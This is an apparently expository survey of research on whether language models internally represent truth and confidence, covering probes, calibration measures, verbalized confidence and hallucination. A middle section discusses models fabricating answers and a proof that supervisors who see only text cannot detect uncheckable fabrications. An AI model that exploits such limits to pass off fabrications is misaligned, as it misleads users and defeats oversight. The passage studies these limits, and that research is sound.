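# Representing truth and confidence inside a language model, not only in its output

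## What a language model holds internally and what it outputs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or word fragment. Anything a user learns from the model about what is true, or how sure to be, comes from these tokens. But before producing the first token of an answer, the network computes many numbers that the user never sees. Researchers disagree about whether any of these numbers represent how likely a statement is to be true, or how likely the model's own answer is to be right. They also disagree about whether engineers should add such a quantity to models that lack it.

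In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt told the model to give a day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which are wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. Nobody can work out a birthday from general knowledge, so either the model had learned this one from its training text or it had little to go on beyond the usual format of a date. A reader who sees only "03-07" cannot tell whether the date was stored in the model or invented.

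### From the question to the first token

A neural network operates on numbers, so a tokenizer first converts the text into them. The tokenizer is a separate program with a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019). It splits the question into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. An embedding table then maps each number to a vector, which is a list of 768 values in the smallest GPT-2 and several thousand in larger models.

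These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models share an architecture, the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms the information at a single position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the computation as a running sum, because neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result:

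hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention's result + feed-forward network's result

The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one position and layer is called a hidden state. At the last token of the birthday question, the stream starts as that token's embedding. By the top layer, it must contain enough information about the name, the word "birthday" and the requested format for the model to begin a reply.

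Attention lets a model use information it computed at earlier tokens. At every position, each attention head (one of many small units that run in parallel within a layer) computes two vectors from the residual stream and stores them. The key works as an index entry, and the value holds the content. When the model processes a later token, the head forms a query, compares it with the stored keys, and brings in each value in proportion to how well its key matches. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate this with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". A head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward layers there combine the two names and retrieve an association with basketball from the model's weights. Another head moves that association to "plays", where the model predicts "basketball". Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 of these links from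 earlier tokens into the 101st token of a text in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, with each link carrying 128 numbers.

As *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues, the stored keys and values contain nothing that wasn't already in the residual stream, since each is computed from the stream at its own position. But they give that information a second path to later positions. For example, a hidden signal that the name "Kalai" is obscure could travel from the name to the end of the prompt, and then into the answer, without ever becoming text.

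At the last position an unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits *z* into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(token *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*)

The user or operator sets the temperature *T*. A low value concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high value spreads it more evenly. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Suppose the model gives 0.05 to "03", 0.04 to "15", 0.06 to "01", and spreads the rest over other days. Three runs will probably produce three different dates, and the printed dates won't show the distribution they were drawn from.

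Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, list four places in this process where an observer can look for uncertainty: the separate results that heads and feed-forward networks add, the hidden state, the token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings of whole outputs. Each determines the next, with some information lost along the way. Researchers study the hidden state so closely because it may therefore contain information that cannot be recovered from the finished text, though experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

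### Five quantities that go by the same names

"Truth" and "confidence" cover at least five different things in this literature, and the birthday question separates them.

Whether a statement is true is a fact about the world. "Kalai's birthday is 3 July" is false whatever any model computes.

A credence is the probability an agent gives to a statement being true. An agent can have a credence in any statement, including one that a user typed or that nobody has asserted. An agent with no information about Kalai's birthday should have a credence of about 0.003 in each of the 365 or so possible dates. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who ascribe credences to models generally mean literally that the models have internal states that help to explain their behaviour. They think it is plausible that such states exist,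 but find the evidence inconclusive. In their view, information inside a network that predicts truth better than chance would not be enough to show that the model has credences, because a credence must pair a proposition with a degree of confidence in it.

Answer confidence is a narrower quantity, the probability that the model's own answer is correct. For a perfectly coherent agent that has just answered "03-07", it equals the credence in "the birthday is 3 July". In a network the two could differ, because a signal that the name is obscure would predict a wrong answer without assigning a probability to any particular date. A model might therefore have usable answer confidence without having credences at all.

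Next-token probability measures how likely a token is to follow a given text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "03" gets 0.05, the hyphen 0.99 and "07" 0.20, the product is about 0.01. The hyphen scores high because the requested format demands it, not because of anything about Kalai. Many researchers use the geometric mean instead, to avoid penalizing long answers, and this gives the same reply a score of 0.21. A model free to choose its phrasing might also divide its probability between "July 3" and "3 July", so that both would look doubtful even if the model were certain of the date. More generally, Keeling and Street say that no simple rule converts between output probabilities, which belong to tokens, and credences, which belong to propositions.

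Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the token score can change while the answer stays the same. They took the answers of five open models on four question sets and changed only the text before each answer. The mean token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Accuracy was the same in both conditions because the answers were the same, so at most one of those averages could have matched it.

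Verbalized confidence is a certainty that the model states in its text, such as "I am 90% sure". The model generates the "90" by sampling tokens, as it does the rest of its text. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated scores with the probability of the chosen option for 30 models on eight classification tasks. The correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135. This does not show which measure is less accurate, because token probabilities are also an imperfect measure of confidence.

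A model's stated confidence agrees poorly across different ways of asking for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a verbal label, and a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the last format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

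All five can differ for a single reply. The date is false, and the model may hold a credence of 0.003 in it. A signal of obscurity may indicate a 0.05 chance of success on such questions. The token score is 0.21, and the confidence stated in the text may be 90%.

An honest speaker says what it believes, so honesty is a relation between credence and assertion. A model can be honest and mistaken, as when it has a credence of 0.9 in a false date and reports 90%. It is dishonest if it flatly asserts a date in which its credence is 0.01, even if the date is right. A good match between stated percentages and success rates doesn't establish honesty either. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could achieve such a match "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". For example, a model might answer every obscure birthday question with "5% sure" because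 such answers are right 5% of the time, regardless of its credence in the particular answer. If models have no credences, they can be neither honest nor dishonest in this sense, though their percentages can still be accurate or inaccurate.

### Probes and directions

To look for such a quantity in the hidden states, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property, while the language model stays fixed. As a simplified example, suppose a hidden state consisted of just two numbers, so that each statement could be plotted as a point on a graph. Researchers could give the model a few hundred statements known to be true or false and plot the results. The true statements might gather towards the upper right and the false ones towards the lower left, with some overlap. Training the probe would find the straight line that best separates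 the two groups. Researchers call the direction at right angles to that line, pointing towards the true statements, a truth direction if it separates true statements from false ones.

A probe reads a new statement by dropping a perpendicular from its dot to the arrow and measuring how far along the arrow it lands. With an arrow (0.6, 0.8) and a dot at (2, 1), the position is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A typical probe then subtracts a threshold, say 1.0, and passes the result, x, through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives 0.73. The arithmetic is the same for real hidden states, which have thousands of coordinates, though the dividing line becomes a flat boundary of many dimensions.

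That 0.73 is the probe's estimate and may not be the model's. A probe trained on labels for true and false statements is meant to estimate credence, while one trained on labels for the model's right and wrong answers is meant to estimate answer confidence. A probe can also succeed even if the model has computed nothing about its own knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. For factual recall, the probes worked from very early layers. But in nine of eleven combinations of model and question set, the probe at that early layer did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question.

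An accurate probe that beats such baselines shows only that the information is present. As Ferrando and colleagues note, the probe's accuracy is a correlation between hidden states and labels, and does not show that the model uses the information when it predicts. Researchers usually turn next to steering, in which they add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state during a run and observe whether the output changes.

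### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score from any source can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so that 70% of the answers scored at 70% are right. Discrimination is the tendency of right answers to score higher than wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe the standard measures in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. All of them need only a score for each answer and a label of right or wrong.

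Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

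Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

In a set of twenty answers, ten have a confidence of 0.9, and seven of those are right. The other ten have a confidence of 0.6, and six are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.2 in the first group and by zero in the second, so the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. The squared errors sum to 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50 in the first group and 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40 in the second, so the Brier score is 4.90 / 20 = 0.245. The AUROC is only 0.55 because the proportion of right answers is nearly the same in both groups.

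Now keep the twenty answers, thirteen right and seven wrong, and change the scores:

| Confidence given to the same twenty answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for ten (seven right), 0.6 for ten (six right) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for each right answer, 0.85 for each wrong one | 0.33 | 0.255 | 1.00 |

A constant score of 0.65 is perfectly calibrated, since 65% of the answers are right, but useless for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The scores in the bottom row rank every right answer above every wrong one, but they are badly overconfident about the wrong answers. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all twenty answers in that row into one bin lowers its ECE from 0.33 to 0.265 without changing any score.

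The Brier score depends on both properties. It equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit called resolution for separating groups with different success rates, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are overall. For the first row, that is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275, which again gives 0.245. The constant score has the better Brier score because it has no calibration penalty and loses very little resolution.

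The same split appears in real models. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared verbalized confidence, converted to probabilities, with the level of agreement among ten sampled answers. Verbalized confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near the overall success rate of 28%. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Judged by ECE alone, verbalized confidence would look better, even though sampling agreement was more useful for deciding which answers to trust.

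Researchers disagree about whether discrimination or calibration matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because self-reported confidence numbers are often on the wrong scale. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less interpretable and less useful in deployment, where a user sees one answer with one number beside it. An engineer with some labelled examples can rescale a score that ranks answers well until its values match the success rates, but no rescaling will make a constant score rank anything. Discrimination is therefore the more informative test of whether a network contains information about its own reliability, while a person deciding whether to act on "90% sure" needs calibration.

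Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers and found that 146 tested uncertainty scores against correctness, but 81 of those reported only ranking measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Four views

There are four competing views on representing truth and confidence inside a language model. The first is that hidden states already contain such a representation and a suitable method can read it out. The second is that developers must build it in through the training objective or the architecture. The third, more modest view is that well-calibrated outputs are enough, whatever happens internally. The fourth, sceptical view is that there is no such representation to find. These views differ on whether there is one truth direction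 or many, whether hidden states contain more information about truth than outputs show, and whether models use the confidence they represent internally.

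## Why tokens carry confidence poorly

The tokens a model produces, and the probabilities it gives them, are a poor guide to how likely a statement is to be true. All four views respond to this problem. Some of the mechanisms behind it discard information that the network had computed, though reading the hidden states might recover it. Others mix that information with facts about language, which affects any method that starts from token probabilities.

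### One meaning, several wordings

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model spreads its probability over whole answers like this:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.35 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 |
| "Sydney" | 0.30 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

The three correct wordings have a total probability of 0.65, more than twice Sydney's 0.30. But comparing single strings gives 0.35 against 0.30, which looks like a near tie. A small change in the prompt might move 0.06 from the first wording to the second, which would make "Sydney" the most likely string, at 0.30 against 0.29, even though Canberra's total would still be 0.65.

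Researchers call this surface-form competition. The variants may differ only in capitalization, as with "Paris" and "PARIS", an example from *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). Even the same string can correspond to several token sequences. A tokenizer may have a single token for "Canberra", but the model could also produce "Can" followed by "berra", and each sequence has its own probability. The nonstandard sequences usually get little probability, because the training text uses the tokenizer's standard split and the model learns to reproduce it.

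The natural repair is to add up the wordings:

P(meaning *m*) = Σ p(wording *w*), over all wordings *w* that mean *m*

Reading a model's confidence from token probabilities requires deciding which wordings mean the same thing. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask where "probably heads" belongs when the possible outcomes of a coin toss are heads and tails. Software has trouble grouping even much simpler answers. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, examined a common criterion that treats two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. This criterion separated "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" from "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body", since only one of them mentions the body. Splits like this make a model look less certain than it is. Grouping can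 also merge answers that differ in meaning because, as *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) points out, one string often has several meanings.

The analyst must also decide how to handle the remaining 0.05, which *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls unexpressed mass. Dividing by 0.95, the total for the listed answers, raises Canberra's probability from 0.65 to 0.68. That is harmless here, but if most of the probability lay outside the listed answers, the same calculation would make a weak preference look like confidence.

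### Phrasing, ambiguity and ignorance

A model can hesitate between two tokens for very different reasons. In each of these cases it splits its probability evenly:

| Text so far | Next token | Reason for the split | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "London is the" | "biggest" or "largest" | Two phrasings of one fact | Nothing; either will do |
| "The capital of Georgia is" | "Tbilisi" or "Atlanta" | The question fits a country and a US state | Asking the user which Georgia |
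| "The committee first met in" | "March" or "April" | The model never learned the date | Looking it up |

The usual measure of spread is entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which equals one bit in all three rows. Real distributions often combine the three sources, and entropy doesn't show how much each contributes. Once the program has drawn "Atlanta", nothing in the text shows that "Tbilisi" was equally likely, and the model continues from there.

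The mixture can even reverse the meaning of the score. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) used the entropy of each token's distribution to separate grounded answers from fabrications, with an AUROC of 0.757 across four open models. For citations, however, invented references had lower entropy than real ones. They attribute this to the easy format of citations, since a model can fluently produce something in the shape of "Smith et al., 2024", whereas a real reference requires specific details that were rarer in training.

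### Truth belongs to whole statements

Only a complete claim can be true or false. When a model gives Kalai's birthday as "03-07", neither "03" nor "07" is true or false by itself. Later words can also always change what is being claimed. In "The idea that Sydney is the capital of Australia is not correct", the words up to "Australia" contain a false claim, but "not" makes the whole sentence true. A model could therefore give every token before "not" a high probability without any tendency to treat Sydney as the capital.

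The probability of "not" at that point depends on how people write as well as on whether the model represents the claim as false. Sentences that open with "The idea that" often go on to reject the idea, so "not" may be likely whatever the idea is. Writers also leave out what their readers take for granted. Wagner and Abend cite a finding by Paik and colleagues that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

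A researcher reading the truth of a statement from hidden states also has to choose a position, because at "Australia" the network has not yet received the rest of the sentence. In a long answer, each claim needs its own reading, since averaging token probabilities over a paragraph would combine several claims with the words that connect them.

### One token in place of a distribution

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. The hidden state that led to the choice is far larger, and *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) counts 40,960 bits in a state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of systems in which models exchange hidden states directly, notes that a state also reflects the alternatives to the chosen token and their relative probabilities, which sampling discards.

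These figures compare storage capacity rather than useful information. Much of a hidden state may encode grammar, or nothing at all. A token also conveys the full 17 bits only if every token was equally likely. When the model gives 0.99 to one token and 0.01 to another, the sampled token conveys about 0.08 bits on average.

A percentage from 0 to 100 takes under seven bits, so a single token could hold a model's confidence. The limited capacity of a token therefore can't be the whole reason why confidence is missing from the output. The program draws each token to continue the text, and a token that does this well usually doesn't describe the distribution it came from. A model can use more tokens to describe its doubt, but only if it learned to in training.

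Sampling also loses less inside the model than the comparison of bits suggests, because later positions can still read earlier hidden states through the stored keys and values. However, *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) explains that attention carries information to later positions only upwards through the layers. If a signal first forms at layer 25 of 32, the upper layers at the next position can use it, but the lower ones can receive it only through the sampled token. The paper cites an experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions, such as "Who is the mother of the author of this book?" Some models identified the author too late for the remaining layers to find the mother. Feeding the late hidden state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures. The model computes the next-token distribution after the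 last attention layer, so attention can't carry it to later positions at all. Some proposed architectures would feed it back as input.

### Reading a distribution before the first digit

When a model answers with a number, its hidden state can contain a lot of information about the distribution of possible answers that its tokens reveal only slowly. After the digit "1", the model might be writing 1.2 or 1,200, so the probabilities for the first token give little information about the size of the number. The usual way to estimate the whole distribution is to run the model many times.

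Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to avoid those runs. They gave series of numbers to Llama-2-7B, an open model that writes each digit as a separate token, and drew 100 samples of the next number for each series. They then trained probes on the hidden states at the last input token, before the model had written any digit. Each probe predicts the order of magnitude and a rescaled value, so that errors on the largest numbers don't dominate training.

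The probes identified the right order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. For series with values between −1 and 1, their mean squared error in predicting the average of the model's samples was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the input series.

To recover the spread as well, Piskorz and colleagues trained probes to predict quantiles, the values below which a given share of the samples falls. For a share τ, a prediction *q* and a sample *y*, the training loss was

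loss = max(τ(*y* − *q*), (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*))

With τ = 0.95, a prediction one unit too low has a loss of 0.95, and a prediction one unit too high has a loss of 0.05. The average loss is smallest when 95% of the samples lie below *q*. With τ = 0.5, both errors have equal loss, so the best *q* is the median. On four synthetic collections of different scales, the intervals meant to contain 90% of the model's samples contained between 90.5% and 91.3%. In predicting the true next value of the series, a single reading of the hidden states did about as well as the mean of 20 to 25 samples.

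The probes transferred less well to new data. Probes trained on real series covered 88.5% of samples on unseen series from the same datasets, against a target of 90%. Coverage fell to 82.1% on datasets absent from training, and was 67.7% for probes trained only on synthetic series and tested on real ones.

The coverage tests compared the intervals with the model's own output, not with the true values. If the model is overconfident, an interval that contains 90% of its samples may contain far fewer than 90% of the true values. The experiment therefore shows that hidden states contain a summary of what the model is about to produce, but it does not show whether that output will be right. The hidden states also encode the input series, so a flexible probe might compute a forecast from that instead of reading one the language model had already made. Comparing the probe with an equally flexible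 network trained on the raw numbers would be a harder test than comparing it with simple averages.

### A stated percentage is generated text

Token probabilities are hard to interpret, and asking the model how sure it is may not solve this. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, including the percentages they gave, but the training objective doesn't compare a percentage with how often the model is right. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports earlier findings that stated scores imitate the language of the training text and don't reflect the model's uncertainty.

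Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the origin of stated confidence scores in the training data of open models. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence score. They estimated each text's influence by checking whether training on it would push the model in the same direction as training on the test example. In OLMo2-7B, the texts related to the question and answer had the greater influence 1.42 times as often as the generic texts about confidence. In the larger OLMo2-13B the ratio was 0.78, meaning the generic texts more often had the greater influence.

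This is suggestive, but the method has a weakness. When Xia and colleagues repeated the calculation without the model's stated confidence, the ratios changed only slightly, to 1.41 and 0.75. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but it also means the measure barely depends on the number it is supposed to explain, so we can't learn much from it about why a model wrote "0.9" and not "0.6".

Confidence scores can be useful even if models learned to produce them by imitation. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families for a confidence score along with each answer to 100 trivia questions. The scores predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, much better than agreement among three further samples (0.765 and 0.790). These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and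 eight errors. The scores also varied somewhat with wording. When Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers again, using equivalent words, between 4% and 9% of the scores crossed a threshold of 0.8.

Mason and Anand found the opposite. In four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.28 to 0.36, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. The models were most confident about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement, since trivia questions have real answers and many of Mason and Anand's questions don't.

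Scores with an AUROC of 0.28 still contain information, because reversing them would give 0.72. But a user would need to know in advance whether to reverse them, and the two experiments suggest that this depends on the models and the questions.

### Estimating a distribution and predicting a response

Wagner and Abend make a more basic objection to reading confidence from token probabilities. In their ICML 2026 position paper, they distinguish two tasks that call for different probabilities even from a perfect model: distribution estimation, which means matching the frequencies of the possible outcomes, and response prediction, which means returning a single answer that scores as well as possible.

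A loaded die lands on six 40% of the time and on each other face 12% of the time. A model that estimates the distribution should give "6" a probability of 0.4, but a model that has to guess the next roll should always output "6", which is right 40% of the time. Sampling its guesses from the true distribution would make it right only 0.4² + 5 × 0.12² = 23% of the time. Likewise, on days with a 70% chance of rain, a forecaster who must answer yes or no will be right 70% of the time by always saying yes, but only 58% of the time by saying yes on a random 70% of those days.

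A good predictor's token probability for "yes" should therefore be near 1, even though the chance of rain is 0.7. Wagner and Abend consider it a category error to call this overconfidence. They recommend "second-order prediction", in which the model states the probability in its answer. The best reply to "What is the chance of rain?" is "70%", and a model can give that reply a token probability near 1 without contradicting the 0.7 chance of rain.

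Pretraining teaches a model to estimate the distribution of text, which matches the world only if writers report events faithfully and in proportion to how often they happen. Later stages train the model on good responses and then reward it for individual outputs, which favours concentrating probability on the best one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, so the concentration is incomplete. A released model's token probabilities probably lie somewhere between the distribution of text and full concentration on the best output, and an observer has no simple way to tell where.

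Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, compared token probabilities with known theoretical ones. They gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Roll a six-sided die", with five runs of each, and then repeated them with wording that asked for a fair or random choice. Every response was a permissible outcome, but the probabilities were far from the theoretical values:

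| Prompt and model | Most frequent response | Token probability | With "fair" or "random" wording | Theoretical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.167 |
| Coin flip, GPT-4.1 | Heads | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Playing card, DeepSeek | Seven of hearts | 0.6 | 0.994 | 0.019 |

In conversation, both models could state the correct probabilities. The result is a failure for someone who wants simulated dice, but not as response prediction, because "4" is as good a guess as any other face of a fair die. Either way, a token probability of 0.96 for "4" does not show that the model represents a 96% chance of rolling a four.

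The distinction shows that token probabilities need not match the chance of being right. They may still contain information about it, and the AUROC that Mason and Anand found for entropy suggests that they do. Stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, as Wagner and Abend accept, but they argue that better knowledge and reasoning would correct this, whereas correcting token probabilities would require different training data or a different objective. This assumes that training can connect the stated number to something the model has computed about its own reliability. If the model learned to state the number only by imitation, the number would have the right form for second-order prediction but lack that connection.

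### What an observer can establish from text alone

Mason and Anand also argue formally that text cannot be enough. They call a model honest if, with high probability, it gives the correct answer when one exists and abstains when none does. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one possible world the study exists, and in another there is no such researcher.

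Their first theorem concerns a model whose response depends only on the question. Since the question is the same in both worlds, so are the response probabilities. If honesty requires a probability of at least 0.9, the model must give at least 0.9 to the correct answer to be honest in the first world and at least 0.9 to abstaining to be honest in the second. These add up to at least 1.8, but probabilities can't total more than 1. The proof works for any required probability above one half.

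In the second theorem, the model has access to documents, so it could in principle behave differently in the two worlds. A supervisor rewards its responses but can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking a plausible fabrication takes more work than that limit allows, the supervisor sees the same question and the same text in both worlds and must give the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning procedure based on those rewards can teach the model to give the response in one world and abstain in the other. Adding more judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on, because processing a text cannot add information that the text lacks.

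The proofs are computer-checked, so the remaining question is how well their assumptions describe real models. The first theorem holds the model fixed while the world varies. But a real model is trained on text from one world, and if Dr. Yamamoto's study exists, that text may mention it. The theorem applies fully only when the training text would have been the same whether or not the study existed. In those cases the model lacks the information, so showing the supervisor more of the network would not help.

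The second theorem assumes that the model learns nothing relevant from other examples. In practice, a supervisor can easily check some answers, and a model rewarded for abstaining when its documents don't support an answer might also abstain where nobody can check. The proof covers only the uncheckable response, so it doesn't rule this out. Mason and Anand also limit their claim to supervision of deployed models, which excludes training where people can take as long as they like on each example. Their argument about stacked judges leaves out follow-up questions, although a supervisor who asks the same question ten times and gets ten different conclusions learns something from text.

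Mason and Anand's experiments show how much text can reveal when the assumptions don't hold exactly. On 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, the models responded acceptably 75.8% of the time. Mason and Anand then let a judge check 30% of the responses and replace any fabrications it found with an abstention. Choosing which responses to check by length, a property of the text alone, raised the score to 87.6%. Choosing by token entropy raised it to 90.2%, and adding a search for cited sources raised it to 91.8%.

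The impossibility result is therefore about guarantees. If an honest answer and a fabrication consist of the same words and nobody can check them, no judge who sees only those words can tell them apart. Internal signals likewise help only if the network's computation differs between the two cases. Token entropy differed in the useful direction on average, but in the opposite direction for citations. It also did not separate a well-trained "I don't know" from a confident correct answer, because models produce both with low entropy.

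## The view that the quantity is already there and can be read out

On this view, a language model pretrained only to predict text comes to represent what is true and what it has learned, because predicting text well requires both kinds of information. A readout that takes little compute can then recover this information from the hidden states.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses two sentences to illustrate how registering that a statement is false helps a network predict the next words. A writer is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by adding that this is an old misconception, but is more likely to move on to other planets after "The Earth orbits the sun".

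A similar argument applies to what the model has learned. Suppose a model retrieves a date for someone's birthday and gives it probability *p*. If retrieved dates of this kind are right with frequency *q*, and we count all other dates as one alternative, the average training loss is

loss = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. For an obscure name with *q* = 0.05, giving the date a probability of 0.9 costs 2.19 on average, while giving it 0.05 costs only 0.20. Training therefore favours a signal that separates well-learned names from obscure ones, and the network needs that signal before it produces the date.

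The architecture also suggests that a simple readout should work. Each layer multiplies the residual stream by fixed matrices, which amounts to measuring its position along certain directions. Information that many layers use is easiest for them to reach if it lies along a direction, where a linear probe can also measure it.

A model can have information about whether a statement is true and still write falsehoods. When Azaria and Mitchell gave GPT-4 the words "Pluto is the smallest", it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest. "Smallest" is a likely word after "Pluto is the", because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true endings remain once the model has written it. The network may not compute that the sentence is false until after "smallest", even if the hidden state at the end of the sentence represents this.

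The argument is weaker on what the network represents. Much of the training text repeats popular errors, so a signal for "people say this" might predict text just as well as a signal for truth. The network could also use separate signals for separate topics. Experiments are needed to distinguish these possibilities.

### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran the first large tests in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They sampled an answer from a model, put it back into a prompt as a "proposed answer", and offered two options, (A) True and (B) False. They called the model's probability for option (A) P(True). This is an output probability, but it isn't split among different wordings, because each option is a single letter.

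With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall. On short-answer tasks, the model judged its answers better still when the prompt also showed several other answers it had sampled.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is an estimate, made before the model answers, of how likely its answer is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and calculated the share that were right. They added a small output layer, called a value head, to predict this share from the hidden state at the last token of the question. For the largest model, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. The trivia-trained head scored 0.928 on arithmetic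 but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's missing word.

P(IK) also depended on evidence in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, even though the head had been trained on questions alone.

Two things limit how far these results support the view. Kadavath and colleagues updated the whole model while training the head, so they showed that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the prediction was already represented before this training. The head might also have learned how hard a question is for any model. To check this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. On questions that only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions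 that only B answered correctly, it was 0.477 for B and 0.408 for A. P(IK) therefore contains some information specific to each model, but the gaps are small, and much of P(IK) may reflect general difficulty.

### Probes on a frozen model

Azaria and Mitchell left the language model unchanged and trained only a classifier. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each. They trained the classifier, a small network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. When the sixth topic was cities, the training data included no statements about cities, so the classifier could not succeed just by memorizing facts about them.

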